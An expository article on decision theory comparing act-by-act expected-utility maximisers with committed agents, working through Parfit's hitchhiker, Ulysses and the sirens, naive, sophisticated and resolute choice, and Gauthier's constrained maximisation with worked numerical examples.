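# Agents that maximise utility at each decision and agents that keep commitments

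## What separates deciding case by case from keeping a commitment?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they have several options and often cannot be sure what each will lead to. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A series of choices is harder than a single choice, because the act that looks best at each moment does not always belong to the series that looked best at the start.

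At each decision, an *act-by-act maximiser* chooses the act with the highest expected utility, given what it knows and wants at that time. A *committed agent* acts on a plan, disposition or policy it has already adopted, even when another act would then have higher expected utility. Philosophers, economists and game theorists have their own names for agents like these, and do not always mean the same thing by those names.

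The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that an agent misses some benefits of cooperation and self-control if it cannot commit to an option it disprefers. This is a reply to the worry that commitment can seem, in Andreou's words, "either redundant or irrational". If the agent prefers the option anyway, the commitment adds nothing, and if it prefers something else, keeping the commitment looks like a mistake.

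### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a \mid x) = \sum_{o} P_a(o \mid x)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is the act, $x$ is everything the agent has observed so far, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_a(o \mid x)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

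The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter, not just their order. Moving the zero point by adding the same number to every utility never changes which act has the higher expected utility.

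An agent that maximises utility at each decision can be generous or greedy, because utility need not mean money or self-interest. Someone who would rather give to charity than eat a lavish dinner assigns the gift a higher utility, and so maximises expected utility by giving.

Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate $P_a$ when an act is evidence about something it does not cause. The two main theories are causal decision theory, which counts only what the act causes, and evidential decision theory, which also counts what the act is evidence of. Both give the same answer in the example below.

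### Plans, policies and the view from beforehand

A *decision point* is a moment when the agent has options. Theorists draw a series of decision points as a tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a version in which each branch leaving a decision point is an option, and some branches lead to further decision points, often after the agent has learned something new.

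A *plan* lists what to do at each decision point the agent might reach in a given situation. A *policy* is broader, because it assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. "Take the umbrella if the sky is dark, leave it if the sky is clear" is a small piece of a policy. It settles what a walker will do before they look out of the window.

A judgement is *ex ante* when someone makes it before the relevant information arrives or before the first choice. One can judge a whole plan ex ante and also judge each act in it when it is time to act. The two judgements often agree, and then it doesn't matter which kind of agent one is dealing with.

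### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard case where the two kinds of agent disagree is called Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with numbers. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride into the city if the traveller promises to withdraw 1,000 dollars there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise after they arrive, but can detect a lie with 99 percent accuracy. For the traveller, dying in the desert would be as bad as losing 1,000,000 dollars.

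The driver can be an ordinary person. The forum entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes a self-interested driver who does not want the bother of small claims court, and so asks whether the traveller will honestly pay.

A dollar is worth one unit of utility, death in the desert is worth 0, and a free rescue is worth 1,000,000. A payer is a traveller who would pay on arrival, and a non-payer is one who would not. The driver judges which type the traveller is, is right with probability 0.99, and gives a ride only to someone who seems to be a payer.

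| | Driver reads correctly (0.99) | Driver misreads (0.01) | Expected utility in the desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | ride, then payment: 999,000 | no ride: 0 | 989,010 |
| Non-payer | no ride: 0 | free ride: 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The payer's expected value is 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010, and the non-payer's is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Being a payer is therefore better by 979,010 in expectation, even though the best single outcome in the table goes to a non-payer whom the driver mistakes for a payer.

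Now suppose the ride is over and the traveller is standing at the cash machine. Paying leaves her with 999,000 and walking away leaves her with 1,000,000. She already knows how the driver's reading came out, so the driver's accuracy no longer affects the calculation. An act-by-act maximiser therefore walks away. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would do the same under both causal and evidential decision theory. They also argue that refusing to pay is a mistake, but that is a separate and much disputed claim.

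A sincere-sounding promise in the desert does not help the act-by-act maximiser. If she can foresee what she will do in the city, she knows that her promise is false, and the driver is good at detecting lies. She also cannot easily make herself mean it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) observes of a related puzzle that people presumably cannot form an intention to do something while confident that they will not do it.

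How good does the driver have to be? Write $p$ for the driver's accuracy, $B$ for the value of rescue and $c$ for the payment. A payer expects $p(B-c)$ and a non-payer expects $(1-p)B$. Being a payer is better when

$$p(B-c) > (1-p)B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{B}{2B-c}.$$

With the numbers above, the threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. If the driver tosses a coin, the payer expects 499,500 and the non-payer 500,000, so being a payer is slightly worse. Almost any skill at reading people makes being a payer better, because the payment is tiny next to the stake. At a price of 500,000, the driver would have to be right two times in three for the payer to break even, and at a price of 1,000,000, being a payer could never come out ahead.

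The single figure for accuracy also assumes that the driver misreads payers and non-payers equally often. Without that assumption, the comparison depends on the ratio between their chances of getting a ride. Being a payer is better whenever a payer's chance is more than 1,000,000 / 999,000, or about 1.001, times a non-payer's. If a very suspicious driver picks up 2 percent of payers and 1 percent of non-payers, for example, the expected value is 19,980 for a payer and 10,000 for a non-payer. If a kind driver picks up everyone, the ratio is 1 and being a non-payer is better.

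*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses a different scale in its version of the story, counting death as −1,000,000 and a free rescue as 0. With a driver who is 70 percent accurate, the payer's expected utility is −300,700 and the non-payer's is −700,000. The gap of 399,300 matches the formulas above for $p = 0.7$, because moving the zero point shifts both values equally.

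### Three things that go by the name of commitment

So far, "commitment" has meant the traveller paying at the cash machine when walking away would leave them richer. In ordinary speech and much of economics, the word also covers arrangements that work quite differently.

One way to keep a commitment is to remove the option of deviating from it. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens but feared that their song would lure him into danger, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he struggled. The traveller could do something similar by handing over her bank card and its code in the desert, which would leave her nothing to decide in the city.

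Another way to keep a commitment is to leave the option of breaking it open but attach a penalty. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) gives the example of a runner who signs a contract before a ten-mile training session, promising a friend 1,000 dollars if she walks. During the run she may feel that the effort outweighs the benefit, but she will keep running as long as the difference is less than 1,000 dollars. Likewise, at the cash machine, paying is the better choice if the penalty for not paying is above 1,000 dollars.

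Bryan, Karlan and Nelson define a commitment device as an arrangement that makes certain later choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive", so removing an option is the extreme case. At the soft end of their scale is a savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation", where the only penalty for spending the money on something else is feeling bad about it. They restrict the term to devices people use to hold themselves to their own plans, and leave out devices for influencing others. The traveller's contract would fall outside their definition, since its sole purpose is to convince the driver. Both kinds of device work the same way, and *external commitment* is a convenient name for any device that removes later options or changes their payoffs.

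A preference for keeping one's word also changes the payoffs, even without a device. Suppose the traveller would feel so bad about cheating the driver that she would give up more than 1,000 to avoid it. Then paying has the higher utility for her in the city, so she pays as an act-by-act maximiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory treats integrity in general the same way: if an agent cares about honouring past commitments, that concern arguably belongs in the description of the outcomes, and so in the agent's preferences. The entry distinguishes this sharply from choosing against one's all-things-considered preferences.

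The remaining case is *internal commitment*, in which an agent follows through on a plan even though making it did not change her options or payoffs. The traveller can walk away unpunished, and she would be better off doing so even after counting any guilt she would feel. She pays because paying was part of her plan. Philosophers who defend this kind of choice call it resolute.

The two agents differ only in internal commitment. An act-by-act maximiser will use ropes and contracts to bind itself, and will often pay a lot for them. Suppose someone in the desert sells the traveller an enforceable contract with a penalty of 2,000 for not paying the driver. The seller collects the fee whether or not the ride comes through, and the driver still misreads one person in a hundred. Signing turns her into a payer and raises her expected utility from 10,000 to 989,010, less the fee, so signing maximises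 utility at that decision point if the fee is below 979,010. The committed agent gets the same 989,010 without buying a contract. Topper calls this "costless commitment", and finds it odd that an agent should have to pay a penalty to give itself fewer options. The maximiser has a practical problem when nobody is selling contracts, as in the original story.

An observer at the cash machine would have trouble telling these cases apart, because the traveller hands over the money in the same way whether she is honest by preference, under contract, or committed in the internal sense. To know which kind of agent she is, the observer would have to know what the options were worth to her.

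This raises a more radical doubt, that internal commitment does not exist. On this view, if she paid, she must have preferred to pay. The encyclopedia entry on decision theory comes close to this when it suggests that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil an earlier plan would "defy the very notion of preference". But a defence that rewrites the payoffs after every choice could justify any choice. Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that if there is no limit on how finely one may distinguish outcomes, every sequence of choices is compatible with the requirements of rationality. His remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference. Andreou avoids the problem by taking preferences to be comparative evaluations that a choice may or may not reveal. People also act from habit, on autopilot, or by following an earlier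 plan without reconsidering it. On that understanding, an agent can rank walking away above paying and still pay, so the contrast between the two agents makes sense, whereas defining preference as whatever the choice reveals would rule out the second kind of agent.

### What each agent maximises

It is tempting to call one agent a maximiser and the other not. That is misleading, because a committed agent may have picked its plan precisely for its expected utility. *Functional Decision Theory* presents its own theory, which recommends acting as one would have wanted to precommit, as a form of expected utility maximisation alongside causal and evidential decision theory. The difference is in what the agent compares, and from where. The act-by-act maximiser compares the acts now open to it, in the light of what it now knows. The other agent compares whole plans from beforehand, and then carries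 out the winner. (Being committed does not guarantee this. An agent can also stick stubbornly to a bad plan.)

When there is one choice to make after an observation, the relation between the two comparisons fits in a line. Write $\pi$ for a policy and $\pi(x)$ for the act it prescribes after observation $x$:

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{x} P_\pi(x)\; EU(\pi(x) \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that an agent with that policy observes $x$, and the second is the expected utility of the prescribed act once the agent has observed $x$. An act-by-act maximiser maximises the second factor for every $x$. If the first factor is the same under all policies, this also maximises the sum, and the two agents behave alike. This is true of the walker with the umbrella, because the clouds do not depend on the walker's policy.

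In the hitchhiker case, the chance of reaching the cash machine depends on the agent's policy. It is 0.99 for an agent that would pay and 0.01 for one that wouldn't. An agent that maximises utility at each decision refuses to pay once it gets there, which raises its payoff from 999,000 to 1,000,000, but the policy of refusing cuts its chance of getting there to about a hundredth. Comparing acts and comparing policies can also give different answers when nobody is predicting what the agent will do, if the agent's own preferences change over time, as Odysseus expected his to once he heard the Sirens' song.

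## How do naive, sophisticated and resolute agents choose in the same situation?

Odysseus (called Ulysses in most writing on choice over time) knows before he sails that the Sirens' song will change what he wants. His response depends on how he treats his later choices. A *naive* agent ignores its later changes of mind, a *sophisticated* agent predicts them and plans around them, and a *resolute* agent makes a plan and sticks to it.

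The economist Robert Strotz started this classification in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which showed that a consumer who picks the best spending plan today will generally not keep to it when free to reconsider, even if everything turns out as expected. A consumer who fails to notice this is typically what Strotz calls a spendthrift. One who does notice can make an external commitment, which Strotz calls precommitment, or use "consistent planning", choosing the best plan among those he will actually follow. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond extended the analysis from consumption to decisions of any kind, and used the word "sophisticated" for consistent planning. The philosopher Edward McClennen added the resolute agent in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Strotz had no such category, since he thought it irrational to obey an old plan merely because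 it was once the best.

### Three procedures on a decision tree

Suppose a decision tree starts at decision point $n_0$, and $V_n(s)$ is the value that an agent at decision point $n$ assigns to plan $s$. For some agents $V_n$ is expected utility, but the naive, sophisticated and resolute procedures work with any way of ranking plans.

The naive agent chooses the plan with the highest $V_n$ among those still open at $n$ and takes the first step, assuming it will carry out the rest. It chooses again in the same way at the next decision point, using whatever ranking it has by then.

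The sophisticated agent starts at the end of the decision tree. At each final decision point, it works out which act it will prefer when it gets there and rules out the rest. It then moves back one step and compares the acts available there, taking into account what it now expects to do after each one. It repeats this until it reaches $n_0$. Game theorists call this method backward induction.

The resolute agent compares all the plans once, from $n_0$, and carries out the one with the highest $V_{n_0}$. It keeps to that plan even if another option has a higher $V_n$ at a later decision point $n$.

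When $V_n$ is expected utility, the naive and sophisticated agents are both act-by-act maximisers, since each does what looks best when it acts. They differ only in how well they forecast their own behaviour. The resolute agent is a committed agent.

### Ulysses and the sirens

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory draws Ulysses' problem as a tree with two decision points. Before the voyage, he can have the crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation, or he can sail free and later choose between going home and staying with the sirens for good. Suppose that before he hears the song, he assigns a utility of 10 to getting home freely, 8 to getting home tied to the mast, and 0 to staying, and that after he hears it, he assigns 10 to staying and 5 to going home.

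Naive Ulysses sails unbound because that plan, if he followed it, would lead to the outcome he values at 10. Then he hears the song and stays on the island, the outcome he rated lowest when he set out.

Sophisticated Ulysses foresees this. He expects that if he sails free he will stay on the island, which is worth 0, so he chooses the mast, which is worth 8. If he is unsure and thinks he would stay with probability $q$, sailing free is worth $10(1-q)$, so the mast is better whenever $q$ is above 0.2. Being tied to the mast is worth 2 units less than sailing home freely. If he is sure that he would otherwise stay, he would accept a loss of up to 10 units.

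Resolute Ulysses sails free, listens, and goes home anyway. He gets the full 10, if he can do it.

Hammond used a similar decision tree in which the agent cannot bind herself in advance. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes the example, in which a person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. She would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. Her second choice is never to start, and her last is to become an addict. Once she has started, she will prefer to go on. The naive agent becomes an addict. The sophisticated agent sees that she would not follow a plan to take the drug and stop, so she never starts. The resolute agent takes the drug and stops in time. Someone who wrongly believes she is resolute will make the same choices as the naive agent.

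### A gamble in two stages

Ulysses's and the addict's preferences change. An agent whose tastes stay the same can also later want to abandon her plan, if she treats risk in certain ways.

A gambler enters a game with a 75 percent chance of getting nothing. Otherwise, she chooses between 3,000 dollars for sure and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Before the game starts, planning to take the sure sum gives her a 25 percent chance of 3,000, and planning to gamble gives her a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Suppose she prefers the gamble before the game starts but the sure 3,000 when she reaches the choice. Decision theorists call this pattern the common-ratio effect, because multiplying 100 and 80 percent by the same ratio, one quarter, gives 25 and 20 percent.

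One way to end up with both preferences is to give a chance a weight that differs from its probability. Say the gambler multiplies each prize by such a weight, and that she takes 20 and 25 percent at face value but counts an 80 percent chance as if it were 70. Beforehand, gambling scores 0.20 × 4,000 = 800 and the sure sum scores 0.25 × 3,000 = 750. On arrival, gambling scores 0.70 × 4,000 = 2,800, which is less than 3,000. (Someone who cared only about average winnings would have no conflict. The gamble averages 3,200 on arrival, so she would take it at both points.)

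A naive gambler plans to gamble but then takes the sure 3,000, so a trader could make money from her. Suppose she starts with a ticket for the 3,000. She will pay 40 before the game to exchange it for a ticket to gamble, and if she reaches the second stage, she will pay another 150 to change it back. Whether or not she gets through the first stage, she ends up with less money than if she had kept her original ticket.

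If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will take the sure sum, so without a way to commit herself the game is worth 750 to her. A device that forced her to gamble would raise that to 800, so she would pay up to 50 for it at the start, win or lose. The device must be strong, because when she reaches the choice she would pay up to 200 to get out of it. Strotz expected such regrets, and remarked that precommitment would otherwise have no purpose. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

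The resolute gambler plans to gamble and does so. She gets the prospect worth 800 without buying anything. But one time in twenty she reaches the second stage, turns down a certain 3,000 and leaves with nothing.

McClennen studied a version of this game that the agent can decline at the start. As Lotito describes it, entering gives her a 34 percent chance of reaching a choice between 2,400 dollars for sure and a 33 in 34 chance of 2,500 dollars. Declining gives her a 34 percent chance of 2,401 dollars, and 1 dollar otherwise. The naive agent enters intending to gamble, but takes the 2,400 dollars if she reaches the choice. She ends up with a dollar less, at the same odds, than if she had declined. The sophisticated agent declines. The resolute agent enters and gambles if she reaches the choice, which is the plan all three agents preferred at the start.

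### Separability and what each agent gives up

*Separability* is the principle that a choice at a decision point should depend only on what can still happen from there. When the gambler reaches the second stage, she has already avoided the 75 percent risk of getting nothing, so under separability she should choose exactly as she would if a stranger offered her a choice between 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. In McClennen's formal version, an agent finds a way of continuing from a point in the tree acceptable if and only if she would find it acceptable in a new tree that began at that point and had no history.

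Separability is easy to confuse with *dynamic consistency*. An agent is dynamically consistent when the plan she judges best at the start is still the one she judges best at every later point it reaches. Separability instead compares her judgement at a later point with the one she would make there if she had no past.

An agent might be able to set a whole plan going with a single choice at the start, or she might have to carry it out step by step. A further condition from McClennen, normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, requires her to rank plans the same way in both cases.

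The gambler cannot satisfy all of these conditions. Given a button, she would press the one for gambling. If plans carried out in steps rank the same as plans set off by a button, then gambling is also her best plan in the actual game. If she is dynamically consistent, she still judges gambling best on arrival. By separability, she would then choose the gamble from a stranger too. But she wouldn't, since she prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. One of the conditions has to go, and Lotito sets out which one each agent drops:

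| | Same ranking by button or in steps | Dynamic consistency | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | keeps | drops | keeps |
| Sophisticated | drops | keeps | keeps |
| Resolute | keeps | keeps | drops |

The sophisticated agent gives up something she values, since she would pay 50 dollars for a device that binds her to a choice before she learns the result of the first stage. Lotito reports the economist Mark Machina's complaint that agents of this kind can turn down free information.

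### Hammond's argument for expected utility

An agent who maximises expected utility with fixed utilities never has to make this choice between conditions. Set the utility of getting nothing at 0. Beforehand, she prefers to gamble if

$$0.25 \times 0.8\,U(4{,}000) > 0.25 \times U(3{,}000).$$

On arrival, she compares $0.8\,U(4{,}000)$ with $U(3{,}000)$. Her earlier comparison has an extra factor of 0.25 on both sides, which cancels, so she makes the same choice at both points, whatever her utilities are.

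The general reason is the same as for the walker with the umbrella. If an agent's plan cannot change the chance of each piece of news she might receive, the best plan is to continue in the best way after each one. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, adds that she must update her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Her calculation then includes only what can still happen after the news, so she also satisfies separability.

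*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) argues for expected utility from premises about how agents should behave in decision trees. One premise is that only consequences matter, so "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" (quoted in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*). Another is that an agent should behave in the remaining part of a tree as it would if that part were a separate problem. The premises apply to every possible finite decision tree.

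From these, Hammond derives a complete and transitive ranking of prospects that obeys the *independence axiom*. This axiom requires that an agent who prefers one prospect to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportion. The gambler violates it, since mixing both of her options with a 75 percent chance of nothing reverses her preference. If we also assume that small changes in the odds never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, the agent must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

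The terms here are easy to misread. Hammond calls the premise about subtrees "consistency", although it is much closer to McClennen's separability than to keeping a plan. Machina uses "consequentialism" to mean separability, while Hammond uses it for the premise that the shape of the tree does not matter.

McClennen and Machina both avoid Hammond's conclusion by rejecting one of its premises, separability. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) posted a plain-language summary of the theorems, drafted by a language model, which Hammond called very good. In the discussion below it, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that the result concerns how one can represent an agent's behaviour and leaves open how the agent should deliberate, and Grilo agreed. Hammond's framework assumes that some option is always acceptable, so an agent who cannot compare two options and picks one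 arbitrarily looks the same as an agent who finds them equally good.

### When the three agents choose alike

Apart from ties, naive, sophisticated and resolute agents make the same choices when they maximise expected utility, have fixed utilities, update their probabilities by Bayes' rule and remember what they have seen and done, and when nobody responds to what kind of agent they are. The plan that is best at the start then stays best, so there is no later change of mind for the naive agent to overlook, the sophisticated agent to plan around or the resolute agent to resist.

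The agents choose differently in the cases of Ulysses and the addict because their utilities change, but the way they discount the future can also make them choose differently. Strotz showed that a consumer who keeps reconsidering his plan will confirm it in general only if he gives a date $t$ years away a weight of $k^t$, which shrinks at a constant rate. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as it will be in 1957. People with present bias give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so their weights don't shrink at a constant rate.

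An agent who updates her beliefs incorrectly may depart from her plan even when her utilities are fixed. Suppose a doctor accepts before a test that a positive result would justify 60 percent confidence in a diagnosis, but she will feel 90 percent confident when she sees one. If surgery is worthwhile only above 80 percent, she will plan not to operate after a positive result, then choose to operate when she gets one. If she is sophisticated, she will foresee this and want a colleague to make the decision.

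A driver needs to turn off at the second of two identical junctions, but she cannot remember whether she has already passed one. Before leaving home, she may do best to decide on some probability of turning at each junction. When she reaches a junction, she may calculate that a different probability is better. Decision theorists disagree about whether that second calculation is correct.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller has fixed utilities and a good memory, and she updates by Bayes' rule, but her plan changes her chance of reaching the city because the driver responds to what she is like. A resolute traveller pays. A sophisticated traveller foresees that she won't pay, so she cannot honestly promise to. A naive traveller sincerely intends to pay but then doesn't. If the driver can only detect lies, the naive traveller does best, with an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000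 against the resolute traveller's 989,010. If the driver can tell what she will do, she usually stays in the desert.

Naive and sophisticated consumers sometimes arrive at the same plan even though their tastes change. Selden and Wei (2015) give sufficient conditions for this in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*. In some standard savings models, for instance, the two save the same amount if their utility is logarithmic.

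### What McClennen's resoluteness might be

McClennen's account allows two explanations of how a resolute agent follows her plan. On one reading, she is able to bind herself. When the gambler reaches the choice, she would rather have the 3,000, but she gambles because she resolved to. Lotito describes the agent this way, as acting intentionally on a resolve that requires her to choose an option she prefers less.

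On the other reading, a resolute agent's preferences depend on how she reached the choice. When the gambler gets there, she considers the whole prospect she started with, including the 75 percent risk that she has already survived. Machina similarly argues that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. The gambler ranks the options as she did at the start, so she now prefers to gamble and needs no willpower to do it.

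A resolute agent can be read as one who can bind himself to a plan by resolve, or as one who is sensitive to past risks. Both readings lead to the same choice in the two-stage game, but to different choices when Ulysses sails past the sirens. If he can bind himself by resolve, he can sail past untied and go home. If he is only sensitive to past risks, he needs the ropes, because the song changes his mind rather than a risk he has lived through.

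This may explain why the literature disagrees about such cases. Lotito lets the resolute agent try the drug and stop, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that Ulysses' change of attitude puts him outside the conditions under which resolute and sophisticated choice differ. McClennen (1990), in the chapter *Connections*, describes resolute choice as a solution to "a very specific problem", that of agents who do not evaluate prospects by expected utility. That favours the sensitivity reading, at least for the problem the book addresses. But if following through means doing what the plan requires when deviating would be better for the agent, an agent who is sensitive to past risk follows through only if "better" is judged by the preferences she would have in a fresh choice. Only an agent who can bind herself acts against what she prefers, all things considered, at the time.

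### Computing a resolute choice

A resolute agent still has to find a plan to commit to. Backward induction is efficient because it solves each part of the decision tree separately, but a resolute agent can't rely on it because its choice in one part may depend on the rest of the tree. The agent could instead compare all the complete plans at the start, but Jaffray warns that there can be too many for this to be tractable, even in a medium-sized problem.

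Sophisticated choice is easier to compute, but it can lead to a *dominated* plan, which is one that is worse than another plan in every possible case. In Jaffray's example, an agent who dislikes unknown odds bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. She can take a bet that pays 100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow, plus a small bonus of, say, 1 dollar. Her chance of winning is exactly one third, because the coin cancels out the unknown proportion. Or she can see the coin first and then choose a colour, with a bonus of 2 dollars for betting on black after heads or on yellow after tails, and no bonus for red.

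Waiting and then betting on black or yellow as the coin indicates always pays 1 dollar more than the immediate bet. But once the agent has seen the coin, black and yellow have unknown odds again, and she will bet on red. Because she foresees this, waiting is worth 33.33 to her and the immediate bet 34.33, so she takes the immediate bet.

As a remedy, Jaffray treats the agent at successive moments as a series of selves who can cooperate. In the least demanding form of cooperation, which he calls justifiable choice, each self promises only to avoid acts that are not part of any undominated plan. One removes those acts from the decision tree and applies backward induction to the rest. The agent will then never pay to end up back where she started or to avoid information. She may still follow a dominated plan, because acts from different undominated plans can combine into a dominated one.

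A stronger procedure prevents this. It first generates a set of undominated plans by choosing various probabilities for the possible events and finding the plan with the highest expected gain under each, which backward induction can do quickly. It then works back through the tree, keeping only continuations that belong to a plan in the set and choosing among them by the agent's real preferences. The resulting plan is always undominated, but later selves may have to give up a lot to follow it. Jaffray therefore also considers selves who will accept a loss only up to a fixed limit, in which case the procedure may find no plan that all of them accept. These limits make resoluteness a matter of degree, measured by how much each self will give up. Jaffray acknowledges that the procedure doesn't explain why a later self would give up anything. He answers that the selves share some interests and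 cannot hide their intentions from one another.

### Statistical rules before and after the data

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they choose a method before seeing their data. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe a regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs and then rejects a drug whose trial results satisfy it. Likewise, a researcher may register a flexible method of analysis in advance and then drop it because the estimate is too noisy.

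This conflict does not arise for a Bayesian with a single prior, for the reason Jaffray gives. Many econometricians instead use rules that minimise the maximum regret across states of the world. A rule's regret in a given state is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best that any available rule could achieve in that state. This approach requires no prior, but without a prior there is nothing to update, so it is unclear what the same person should want after the data come in.

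Lim and Park use a known result to make the question precise. Under suitable conditions, the minimax-regret rule is also the best rule for a Bayesian with a particular prior, called the "least favourable" prior. After the data arrive, the rule's recommendation is still best for that Bayesian. If the researcher then judges that the updated prior is not a sensible basis for a decision, she will be tempted to deviate from the rule.

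Lim and Park's alternative is a set of criteria for choosing rules that are optimal before the data arrive and remain optimal after each possible result. The researcher needs a probability distribution over the data she might see, but not over every possible state of the world. An economist evaluating a cash-transfer programme, for example, may have a good idea of what such studies tend to find without having a prior over everything that could have produced the findings. The researcher also specifies how she will judge her options once she has the data, for instance by the worst case within a confidence region, and picks the rule with the best average score by those judgements. Lim and Park identify her with Strotz's sophisticated agent, because she bases her judgement beforehand on the judgements she expects to make afterwards. She has no reason to abandon her rule when the results arrive,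 whereas a researcher tempted to abandon a minimax-regret rule would need resolve, or someone to hold her to it.

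## What is a constrained maximiser, and when does it beat a straightforward one?

Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents differ in how they deal with their own later choices, while the philosopher David Gauthier's two kinds of agent differ in how they deal with other people. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what it expects will bring it the most utility, so it keeps an agreement only when no alternative has higher expected utility. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by cheating them. Gauthier introduced the idea in "Reason and Maximization" (1975) and developed it in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tries to derive moral constraints from self-interested choice.

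Gauthier's test case is the one-shot *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each decide, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose two armed neighbours have agreed to disarm. Disarming is cooperating, and staying armed is defecting. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0, and write $u''$ for mutual cooperation and $u'$ for mutual defection. With $u'' = 2/3$ and $u' = 1/3$, each neighbour's payoffs are:

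| | Other disarms | Other stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm | 2/3 | 0 |
| Stay armed | 1 | 1/3 |

Each neighbour gets 1/3 more utility by staying armed, whatever the other does. Two straightforward maximisers therefore both stay armed and get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each by disarming. As Darwall puts it in *Rational Agent, Rational Action*, Gauthier therefore regards the usual theory of rational choice as in a certain way self-defeating. People who live by the theory do worse by its own standard than people who keep their agreements. An external commitment device, such as police or a penalty clause, would solve the problem, but the neighbours have none.

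### The official definition

*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) quotes the two-clause definition of a constrained maximiser from *Morals by Agreement*. The first clause describes the arrangements she is willing to join. A *joint strategy* gives every player a part, and she is conditionally disposed to play hers if she would expect enough utility from everyone playing their parts. That utility must be at least what she would expect if everyone pursued individual strategies, and close to what a fair bargain would give her. Gauthier measures each person's concession as a share of the most she could have gained, and a fair bargain keeps the largest concession as small as possible. For the two neighbours, the fair bargain is that both disarm.

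The second clause determines whether she acts on this disposition. She estimates how likely the others are to cooperate, and from that the utility she can expect if she cooperates too. She cooperates only if this is more than she would expect if nobody cooperated.

She therefore compares cooperating with universal defection, not with what she could get by defecting herself. If she thinks her neighbour will disarm with probability $x$, disarming is worth $2x/3$ to her, and she does it when $x$ is above 1/2, because that is when it beats the 1/3 she gets if both stay armed. At $x = 0.9$, she disarms and expects 0.6. A straightforward maximiser would stay armed, because that would bring 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.93. At $x = 0.3$, disarming is worth only 0.2, so she stays armed too, and the two kinds of agent behave alike among people who won't cooperate.

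A constrained maximiser forgoes the gain from cheating on an agreement even when nobody would ever find out. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh, 1989) quotes Gauthier as saying that constrained maximisation "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise". Someone who keeps agreements only to protect a reputation is a straightforward maximiser who considers long-term effects.

### When everyone can see what everyone is like

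Gauthier asks which disposition would bring an agent more utility, taking everyone else's dispositions as given. He considers two arguments that give opposite answers, and endorses the second. In the first, others are equally likely to cooperate whatever the agent is like, so the straightforward maximiser does better because it cheats everyone who cooperates. In the second, dispositions are fully visible, and constrained maximisers cooperate only with one another. A straightforward maximiser then gets $u'$, the utility of not cooperating, from everyone. A constrained maximiser expects $r u'' + (1-r)u'$, where $r$ is the share of constrained maximisers and $u''$ is the utility of cooperating with one, and this is higher than $u'$ for any $r$ above zero.

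In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel finds flaws in both arguments. He maintains that a more modest version of the one Gauthier rejects can be right for some individuals, depending on their probabilities and values. Much depends on whether other people respond to what the agent is like, as the driver did in Parfit's hitchhiker.

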